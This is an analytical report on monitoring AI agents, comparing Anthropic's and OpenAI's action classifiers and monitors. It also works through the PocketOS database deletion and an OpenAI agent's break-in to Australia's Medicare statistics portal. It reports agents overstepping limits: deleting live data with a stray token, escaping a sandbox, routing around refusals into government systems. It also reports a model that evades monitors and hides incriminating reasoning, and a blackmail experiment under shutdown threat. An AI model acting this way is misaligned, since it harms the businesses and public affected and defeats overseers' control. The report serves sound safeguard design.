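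Anthropic tested other combinations on overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The classifier did worse when it also read the explanations and results. It missed the fewest cases when it read only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to block, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, the second stage rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding.

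| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 0.4% figure is fairly precise because the sample is large. The 17% miss rate is about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

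In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not asked it to overwrite the branch's history. Snowflake's detector made the opposite mistake, raising false alarms about risky actions because it did not detect that somebody had authorised them.

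Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse for someone who carefully checks every action, but few people seem to do that. In a study Anthropic reports, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

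The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful. The study therefore doesn't show how well an engineer would protect a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### OpenAI's two kinds of monitoring

Codex can normally work inside its sandbox without asking but needs approval to act outside it. With Auto-review, those requests go to a separate model instead of the user. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

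Trębacz and colleagues do not say how many of the seven were dangerous, so readers can't calculate the precision. In a sample of real requests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of those that users had approved. The other 0.9% were false alarms only if the users were right to approve them, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that users approve commands they don't fully understand.

Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, though testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. A more basic limitation is that it never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox, or an escape the agent makes without asking. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that was told to post its results only to Slack but got around the sandbox's restrictions and published them on GitHub.

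After this and similar failures, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the agent's whole trajectory. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI tested it by recreating a small set of situations in which the agent had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no rates.

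That judgement affects the result, because whether an attempt to end processes counts as a serious miss depends partly on whether it succeeded. In one of the "low-severity" misses, the agent tried to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, and failed only because the command timed out. Snowflake's one confirmed case among the engineers was an agent that ended a process for all users of a workspace.

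OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, until that summer, monitoring focused on the internal deployment and reinforcement learning of the most advanced models. It did not cover every training run or other use of models with tools. Monitoring must now cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it covers every use with tools for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at each token (a word or part of a word), then pass possible problems to more expensive AI investigators. The post does not give the number of alerts or any error rates.

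In preliminary experiments, OpenAI tested Auto-review on runs from its agents' July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reports that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

### A million actions

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions in a month, 100 of which are out of scope. If its monitor has the combined error rates of auto mode's two stages, it catches 83% of the out-of-scope actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of the others.

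It catches 100 × 0.83 = 83 real cases and raises 999,900 × 0.004, or about 4,000, false alarms. Of the roughly 4,080 alarms, only 83 are real, a precision of 2%.

In general, if b is the share of actions that are out of scope, c is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the share of permitted actions that it wrongly flags, then

precision = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

The same monitor can therefore have a very different precision in another company.

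| Out-of-scope actions per million | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

Bad actions are so rare here that catching more of them hardly improves the monitor's precision. Catching all 100 would raise it only from 2% to 2.4%. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag fewer than one permitted action in 12,000, about 1/48 of the 0.4% it flags now.

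Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often agents exceed their scope. In a trial with ordinary engineers, Snowflake confirmed one serious case in about 12,000 trajectories, each of which can contain many actions. The trial may have missed some cases, but its result doesn't suggest that 100 in a million is unrealistically low.

Overall accuracy is misleading when out-of-scope actions are this rare. In its plans for the detector, Snowflake mentions 98.2% accuracy from fast decision models, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of the million actions correctly, since only 100 are out of scope.

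### What a second stage changes

The first stage of auto mode alone would catch about 93 of the 100 out-of-scope actions but also block about 85,000 permitted ones, so only one alarm in 900 would be real. The second stage would remove about 81,000 false alarms, along with about ten real ones.

This is a good trade if the worst action would waste an hour of somebody's time, but not if any of the ten could wipe the company's records. The company might therefore keep the stricter first-stage decision for a few dangerous kinds of action. Similarly, Anthropic has now designed auto mode's classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Somebody who wants to do that has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

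Auto mode's second stage analyses the same text as the first at greater length, so it cannot find an authorisation recorded elsewhere. Snowflake's second stage also receives the user's role and authorised scope. This extra information is likely to help more than longer analysis, because the missing fact is usually whether somebody had permission.

Extra information can also reduce misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic does not report whether false alarms increased.

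Suppose the company adds a third check, a program that looks for a maintenance request covering the flagged action. If this cleared 90% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, about 400 false alarms and 75 real ones would remain, and precision would rise to 16%. The program must read maintenance requests from a system the agent cannot edit, or the agent could authorise its own actions.

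### Reviewers' time

None of the three companies reports how long a person takes to review an alarm. If each review took five minutes, 4,080 alarms would take 340 hours, about a month's work for two full-time people. At $60 an hour, that would cost about $20,400, or nearly $250 for each real case. With only the first stage, the reviews would take about 7,100 hours, a month's work for 44 people.

Five minutes may be too little time to review a session. Snowflake's reviewers looked at the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome. If each session took them half an hour, they spent about 14.5 hours for every case they confirmed. Snowflake says it now processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them. That is at most 36 a day, which could still take up to 18 hours to review at half an hour each.

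Reviewers also become less attentive. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company's reviewers would see 48 false alarms for every real one, so they might start approving by habit too.

Auto mode avoids most of this work by telling the agent why it blocked an action. The agent then looks for a safer method, so a false alarm usually causes one retry. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. But nobody has to review an isolated blocked attempt, even if it was an early sign of something worse. The company could log the blocks and have somebody read a sample, plus all blocks from agents with unusually many.

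OpenAI handles its most serious alarms differently. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. False alarms that they can't disprove in time also stop useful work, so the rule is practical only if such alarms are rare. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

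Too many false alarms can make people stop using a monitor. OpenAI chose to accept a somewhat lower catch rate for its code-review agent because users tend to bypass a slow or noisy check.

### Zenity's tests of early warning signs

A monitor could also look inside the model for signs that it is about to misbehave, as the first stage of OpenAI's new system does. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, tried three ways of doing this, but the detectors worked only on data similar to their training data. Recent cases of agents deleting databases and mailboxes prompted the research, but the experiments used advice questions and staged scenarios instead of real deletions.

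In the first experiment, researchers compared a normal model with one deliberately trained to misbehave. They gave both the same prompts and calculated the average difference in their internal activity. A detector based on this difference separated the two models perfectly on held-out examples of the same kind. But it recognised the corrupted model rather than bad behaviour, so it raised no alarm when the researchers made the normal model begin an answer with harmful advice, or when the normal model misbehaved under pressure in a simulated task.

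The second experiment used 500 medical, legal and security questions, each with a subtly harmful answer. The researchers gave the model the first 15% to 55% of the harmful answer and let it continue. They then trained a detector to predict from the model's internal activity whether the model would correct itself. The model did so about 76% of the time, so a detector that always predicted a correction would be right that often. The best trained detector improved on this by only about five percentage points. When the researchers trained it on one subject and tested it on another, it gave no benefit in five of the six combinations.

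In the third experiment, a model playing an office assistant learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. An internal pattern associated with desperation grew stronger as the story became more threatening. When the researchers strengthened the pattern artificially, the rate of blackmail rose from about 5% to 20%. But a random change of the same size raised the rate to about 17%, and patterns for unrelated subjects such as cats and geography also increased it, so most of the effect seems to have come from disturbing the model at all.

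Zenity concludes that a company needs a security vendor who knows its agents and data, but Zenity is itself a vendor and benefits from that conclusion. The experiments support testing a detector on the company's own agents and retesting it when the agents' work changes. They don't show that OpenAI's classifiers fail, because OpenAI can train those classifiers on records of its own agents.

### Why misses are harder to count

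The company can find its false alarms by reviewing the 4,080 alarms. The 17 out-of-scope actions that the monitor missed are among the 996,000 actions that it passed. A random sample of 1,000 of those would have less than a 2% chance of including any of the 17. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, somebody would have to read about 160,000 actions, which would take nearly 2,700 hours at a minute each.

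Sampling works better if the company knows which kind of action to check. Suppose all 17 misses were deletions and the monitor had passed 10,000 deletions in total. A random sample of about 1,600 of those deletions would have a 95% chance of including at least one miss. Sampling this way cannot find dangerous actions of a kind that nobody thought to sample.

Another method is to collect known cases and see how many the monitor catches. Anthropic's 52 real cases came from sessions where an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to detect. Synthetic cases are easier to produce in large numbers, but the people who write them may make the danger more obvious than it would be in real work.

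A company can also use other models to look for problems its monitor missed. Snowflake had three models independently review every trace, including those its monitor had passed, and sent the traces they disagreed on to people. This can reveal many errors without people having to review every trace. But if all three models make the same mistake, no person sees the case.

The miss rate can depend heavily on the choice of test cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which the permitted and forbidden targets were very similar. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked. Some of the 253 actions in the test were of kinds the classifier never checks, but it still missed 70% of the forbidden actions it did check. This is a second-hand account of one test and deserves less weight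 than the original results, but it fits Anthropic's explanation that the classifier has trouble judging consent.

| Test cases | Monitor | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to hijack the agent | Auto-review | 0.7% |
| Synthetic data leaks | Auto mode | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | Auto mode | 7% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | Auto-review | 9.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the study of testers | Auto mode | 11% |
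| Real overeager actions | Auto mode | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous instructions | Auto mode | 81% |

The tests used different versions of auto mode, so the table cannot show whether auto mode improved. It also does not show which company's monitor is better.

Auto-review did worse in a test commissioned by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, in which Trajectory Labs hid hostile instructions in material that agents would read. With Auto-review on, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access and no review. Auto-review therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, whereas it caught 99.3% of OpenAI's synthetic attempts. OpenAI has since released a new version. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with no monitor, so that result is due more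 to the models than to auto mode.

A fall in the number of alarms is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes this to better alignment, and its other evaluations support that. But it found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and could sometimes evade those monitors when instructed to. The number of flags alone cannot show how much of the fall came from better behaviour rather than missed misbehaviour.

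## PocketOS: a database deleted with a valid credential

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for managing reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent had found a genuine access token, so the hosting company's system accepted the command. This happened during ordinary use, with no attacker involved.

### A Friday afternoon task

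The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. By his account, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where the company tests changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided, without asking, to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

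To do that, the agent needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single command to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the production database, the live data customers relied on. According to Crane, this took nine seconds. Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old.

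Within ten minutes Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

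Railway restored the data on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes both men as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch, so most of the two days was spent waiting. It is unclear when Cooper understood the problem. In his post, Crane quotes an early reply from Cooper but also complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete and notes that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented.

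### What the two companies dispute

Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token to one operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned him a token for domains could also delete volumes. Railway's Abdelwahab answers in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway did offer narrower tokens, for a workspace, a project or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access.

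Both may be partly right. Railway had tokens that covered smaller areas, but none of the types Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains, except in a separate system for third-party apps.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane says Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation as warning that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says the command made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Customers had no reason to count on those disaster backups. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and a Railway employee replied in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

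Nobody has established why the agent deleted anything. When Crane asked, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. The rule it quoted prohibits destructive *git* commands, which change a code repository, so read literally it did not cover deleting a volume. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview with Crane, warns that an agent can write a fluent explanation with no causal connection to what happened. Zenity Labs suggests that training rewards agents for completing tasks, so they try to work around obstacles, for example by looking for keys after a login problem. This explanation fits the case, but Zenity Labs says it cannot be sure without the full session record.

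### Why no request was refused

A server normally checks whether a token is genuine and whether it has permission for the requested operation, and this token passed both checks. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API carried out the request just as it would have for a developer's command line or an automated pipeline. An alarm on refused requests would therefore not have gone off.

The deletion was still out of scope, because the token was meant for managing domains and the task concerned staging. Railway's system had no record of either fact. As with the Replit deletion, written instructions were the only barrier between the agent and the live data.

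The credential mismatch may have involved a refused login, though Crane does not describe it in detail. An alarm at that point would have come before the deletion but would have looked like a common configuration error. Airia's *Beyond Content Guardrails*, which promotes the company's own check on actions, points out that a scan for hostile instructions or leaked personal data would not have helped either.

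### Alarms that might have sounded

A tripwire could fire when a credential is first used for a new kind of operation. If PocketOS had only used the token to change domains, the first attempt to delete a volume with it would have stood out. Railway was in the best position to notice, because it received every request that used the token. The typical false alarm would be a developer starting to use an old token for a new job.

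An alarm that goes off when a new program first uses a credential might also have worked. The agent sent its command with curl, a general-purpose tool, whereas Crane had created the token for Railway's own command-line program. But one program can easily identify itself as another. An alarm for credentials used from a new machine would probably not have gone off, because the token was already on the user's computer and the agent seems to have been running there.

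PocketOS could also have set an alarm for any deletion during a task that shouldn't delete anything. Before the agent started, someone would have had to record that the job was limited to staging and required no deletions. Checking commands against that record is simpler than asking a second model to judge every action before it runs, but it raises a false alarm when a task unexpectedly needs to delete something.

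A monitoring program could have given an earlier warning, when the agent opened the file containing the token. Many tokens have a recognisable format, so a program could search for them in whatever the agent reads. But coding agents open configuration files constantly, and a company that can find its stray tokens this way would do better to remove them.

### Nine seconds against five minutes

Even a correct alarm can come too late. It prevents harm only if

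D + R < T

where D is the detection delay, R is the response delay and T is the time from the event to irreversible damage. For PocketOS, T was at most nine seconds. Strictly, the damage turned out to be reversible, but after nine seconds PocketOS could no longer undo it without Railway's help.

If an alarm had sounded the instant the agent sent the command, someone would have had less than nine seconds to understand it and revoke the token. Taking five minutes to do so would have been about 33 times too long.

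A heartbeat from the agent every five minutes would not have detected the deletion, because the agent did not crash and could still answer Crane's questions afterwards. A heartbeat from the database would have stopped. With the same five-minute interval and a two-minute grace period, the alarm would have sounded two to seven minutes after the deletion.

| Signal | Detection delay | Response delay | Result against a limit of nine seconds |
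|---|---|---|---|
| Instant alarm to a person | 0 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes 51 seconds too late |
| Database heartbeat every five minutes | 2 to 7 minutes | 5 minutes | About 7 to 12 minutes too late |
| Agent heartbeat every five minutes | No alarm | None | Nobody responds |
| Instant alarm to a program that revokes the token | 0 | Under 1 second | In time only if the deletion can still be cancelled |

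Shortening the heartbeat interval would not solve this, because the database's heartbeat stops only once the database is going offline. The fast program in the last row might not have helped either, because Railway's API ran the deletion as soon as it accepted the request and offered no way to undo it. Revoking the token a moment later would probably have been too late, so the decision whether to allow the deletion had to come before the command ran.

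Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that ServiceNow promoted a "kill switch" for agents at its conference in May 2026, using the nine-second deletion as a selling point. That switch has the same difficulty, because a person could not have reached it in time. ServiceNow itself notes that the agent worked much faster than Crane could review.

A fast automatic stop is more useful when the damage builds up gradually. Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* (September 2026) that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or about 480 a second if the rate was steady. At that rate, a tripwire set at 1,000 deletions would have gone off after about two seconds, and a program that stopped the agent one second later would have limited the loss to roughly 1,500 files. A person who took a minute to respond would have saved about 18,000 files, and one who took five minutes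 would have saved none.

### Narrowing the token

If the token had been limited to staging, Railway would have rejected the deletion. The rejection could have raised an alarm, which would have made the simplest tripwire useful again.

But Crane needed the token to manage domains, presumably including those of the live service. A token limited to the production environment might still have deleted that environment's volumes. Only limiting the kinds of operation the token could perform, as Crane asked for, would have solved the problem completely.

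The main drawback is extra administration. A company with five projects, each with a staging and a production environment, would need to store and replace ten tokens instead of one. An agent whose token is too narrow also stops halfway through legitimate work until somebody widens the token's permissions. These problems are minor for routine jobs, because the permissions they need rarely change.

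Railway recommends connecting agents through its own server, which offers a fixed set of tools, uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the agent can access. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and the server gives no protection if the agent finds another token on the same computer and calls the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did. Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

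### Asking before a deletion

Crane also wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message to a person. Typing the volume's name is a weaker check, because an agent can do that too. A confirmation by phone would have delayed the deletion until Crane answered.

He would still have had to recognise the mistake, and a request that identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers would have been little help. The message should include the environment, the service that uses the volume and the time of its last change. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, 2026) describes a case in July where Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one, and backups saved only some of the data. In such a case, the service that stores the data should supply these details,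 because the agent's description could repeat its mistake.

Requiring approval is more disruptive than narrowing the token because it interrupts work each time. Automated pipelines rely on API calls that run without confirmation. A pipeline that deletes a temporary test database every hour would need 24 approvals a day and would stall overnight, and whoever received the requests would soon approve them by habit. At most companies, requiring approval only for production volumes would reduce this to a few requests a month, provided the volumes were labelled correctly.

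### Making deletion slow

Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours so that customers could undo a mistake, but it did not do this for volumes deleted through its API. After the incident, Railway added the same delay to the API command. In another support thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, staff confirmed to sungkhum that the change had been made.

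This raises T from nine seconds to 48 hours. A person who takes five minutes to respond is then fast enough, and even if nobody had acted for 30 hours, 18 hours would have remained. PocketOS would probably still have gone offline, but Crane could have restored the volume himself.

An agent or pipeline can carry on as soon as the system accepts its deletion request, so the delay does not hold it up. The main drawback is the extra storage. If a pipeline creates and deletes a 10-gigabyte test volume every hour, the host has to keep 48 deleted volumes at any time, or 480 gigabytes. Companies that must erase personal data immediately would need an exception, which an agent should not be able to use.

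Of the three safeguards, this one offers the most protection for the least disruption, but somebody has to notice the deletion before the delay runs out. PocketOS's customers work on Saturdays, so they could notice a deletion made on a Friday. But if an agent deleted the invoice company's database at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the data would be gone by 4 p.m. on Sunday, before the accounts staff returned. Each scheduled deletion should send an alert to somebody on duty, or the delay should be longer than the longest holiday.

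A company should also check which commands the delay covers. In another support thread, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, Subham was told that deletions through the API or the command line were immediate and permanent. That exchange may predate the change or concern a different route. A company could test any given command by using it to delete a test volume and then trying to restore the volume.

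The delay does not apply to commands inside the database, which can erase every table and leave the volume in place. docrocket-mad reported such an accident in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* and was told that the safeguards in the PocketOS case did not cover it. Before the incident, Railway's documentation page *Backups* listed daily, weekly or monthly copies, so even an intact daily copy could lack almost a day of bookings. Railway now also offers an optional archive, in separate storage, that can restore a database to any moment within a set period. An agent with an account-wide token might be able to delete that archive too, so PocketOS should keep at least one copy under an account that the agent's credentials cannot reach.

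## The Australian Medicare portal: access discovered weeks later

Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, did not notice when an OpenAI agent broke into its statistics portal in June 2026. Staff learned of the intrusion 84 days later from an email OpenAI had sent to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

The intrusion happened while OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The models were supposed to answer such questions from published statistics, according to the company's statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

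Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency. At around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, still 18 June in the United States, it got into Services Australia's portal, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal held only aggregate statistics, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting.

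### No alarm at either end

Neither OpenAI nor the government has said that an alarm went off at the time. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began reviewing past training and evaluation runs and found the portal intrusion. Its security team had recorded the case by 12 August.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
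| 12 August | OpenAI has an internal record of the intrusion by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Security staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 p.m. | Services Australia takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the intrusion | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister's announcement reaches the public | 97 |

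The agent's run had ended long before anyone could have stopped it. The delay still mattered because the portal stayed vulnerable for 88 days, and anyone else could have exploited the same weakness. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the intrusion and at least 29 more to report it. Services Australia then took less than six days to confirm the weakness and close the portal.

It is unclear why OpenAI had no alarm. The company has said that its monitoring did not cover every training run until that summer, but it has not said whether this run was covered. It did keep records. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, said in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". Korman's firm benefits from such doubts, but OpenAI took two months to find the case, which supports his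 criticism.

The Australian government's systems also failed to detect the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

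A tripwire on file changes might have worked at the portal. According to OpenAI's email, the agent created a small test file on the server and read it back. On a server that only publishes statistics, new files should appear when staff add data or update the software, which would rarely happen at five in the morning. A program that compared the server's files with a stored list every ten minutes could have raised an alarm that same morning, provided the file was still there.

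### Why the notice took a month

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected. But the email it sent after the extra month was still inaccurate. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, whereas its public statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Between the two, a briefing for the responsible minister repeated the email's claim and described the incident as "low impact". OpenAI may have discovered the access to credentials only after sending the email, which would be a good reason to send a partial notice early and correct it later.

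OpenAI also chose a poor channel. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon as saying that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. OpenAI wrote to a general address that Services Australia checked once a day, and the message waited almost 36 hours. More senior contact was possible, since HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a news report, says that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice.

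No rule set a deadline, and OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notifying anyone was at their own discretion. Five days before the email, OpenAI had promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. In November, Albanese announced that Australia would make such reports mandatory and create an AI regulator, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government planned to introduce the legislation in 2027.

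Kwon said that OpenAI now notifies those affected even before it fully understands what happened. It also monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for any unintended interaction with the internet. He said this had let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. That is about 40 times faster than in the Medicare case if he was counting from the intrusion itself, or about 15 times faster than the 29 days if he was counting from the alarm.

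### A refusal followed by another route

The agent met several refusals before it succeeded. AIHW's access controls had already stopped it, and Albanese said the Medicare portal also had clear obstacles, which the agent got around. Chetan Arora, who studies software and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that the system should have treated a denial followed by a different attempt as "a red flag, not routine background noise".

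The argument is attractive because nobody has to foresee the particular weakness an agent will use. But web research agents routinely fail to open pages, and a good one tries something else each time.

Suppose a company's research agents make 100,000 web requests a day and 5% of them fail. If every failed request that an agent followed with another attempt raised an alarm, the company could get 5,000 alarms a day. Reviewing a day's alarms at five minutes each would take about 417 hours.

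Most of these failures have nothing to do with permission. A page may have moved, a server may be overloaded, or a site may limit how quickly visitors can make requests. If nine in ten are of this kind, 500 real refusals remain. The agent will usually then go elsewhere, for example to a published report that contains the same figure. If it does so 95% of the time, that leaves 25 cases a day in which it keeps trying to get the material it was refused, and these take about two hours to review. The percentages are invented, but they show how much the rule depends on distinguishing an agent that goes elsewhere from one that tries to get around the refusal.

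| What the agent meets | What it does next | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The server is too busy to answer | It repeats the request a minute later | No |
| The site asks it to slow down | It waits and then continues | No |
| The site asks it to slow down | It spreads its requests over several addresses to avoid the limit | Yes |
| A report requires a login | It finds the figure in a public annual report | No |
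| A report requires a login | It looks for another way into the same server | Yes |
| The payroll database refuses the invoice agent | It asks the overseer for access | No |
| The payroll database refuses the invoice agent | It tries a different account | Yes |

A program can't always tell these cases apart. Some servers return "not found" for restricted pages to avoid revealing that they exist. AIHW is a harder case. OpenAI's agents used outside browsing and download services to retrieve statistics from its website, but the material appears to have been public. An alarm would have correctly detected the indirect route, but it would have protected nothing secret.

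The rule also has to be applied to a record of the whole task. Arora lists slow, persistent attempts among the things that current monitors tend to miss, because no single attempt looks dramatic. In the Medicare case, the refusals were also spread over two agencies. AIHW could log only the failed attempts there, and Services Australia could log only what happened at the portal. OpenAI was the only party with records of both, so it was in the best position to apply the rule.

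OpenAI could also have applied it with little disruption, since pausing a training attempt by mistake loses some computing time but leaves no customer waiting. The pause would have to be automatic, because an agent can make its next attempt before a person reads the alert. When an agent is working for a customer, it is better to block the second route and have the agent ask the user. That might have helped PocketOS, whose agent looked for another credential after a mismatch, if the mismatch involved a refused login.

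### Searching 50 petabytes

To find other cases, OpenAI is going through its records month by month. According to Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026), the records total about 50 petabytes, which OpenAI calculated would take one person about 66 million years to read. The search uses nearly 7,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. AI systems narrow the results in three rounds before human researchers review them. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

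By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sends a notice when a model has bypassed security controls without authorisation or disrupted a service, and also when OpenAI is unsure whether data was meant to be public. A notice therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent reached private information. In some cases, agents used exposed credentials or posted unwanted material on government and university websites.

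A spokesperson told Metz, Stone and Bleiberg that most of the activity reviewed by late September involved routine research (*OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*). Some of it was more worrying. *Boti OpenAI posegali v spletna mesta več ameriških vladnih agencij*, a Slovenian report based on the BBC's, describes at least 53 cases in which an agent uploaded a photo from ChatGPT users' activity to an outside service. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but the company conceded that these uploads were not an appropriate use of it.

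By the October hearing, the review had found unauthorised activity on at least five Australian federal and state websites, and Kwon said OpenAI knew of no others. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. According to Antipov, the suit alleges at least 80 incidents, some of which exposed employees' personal data. This doesn't conflict with the figure of 100, which is the number of organisations notified. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says it has since added ways to halt dangerous tasks and a 24-hour response team.

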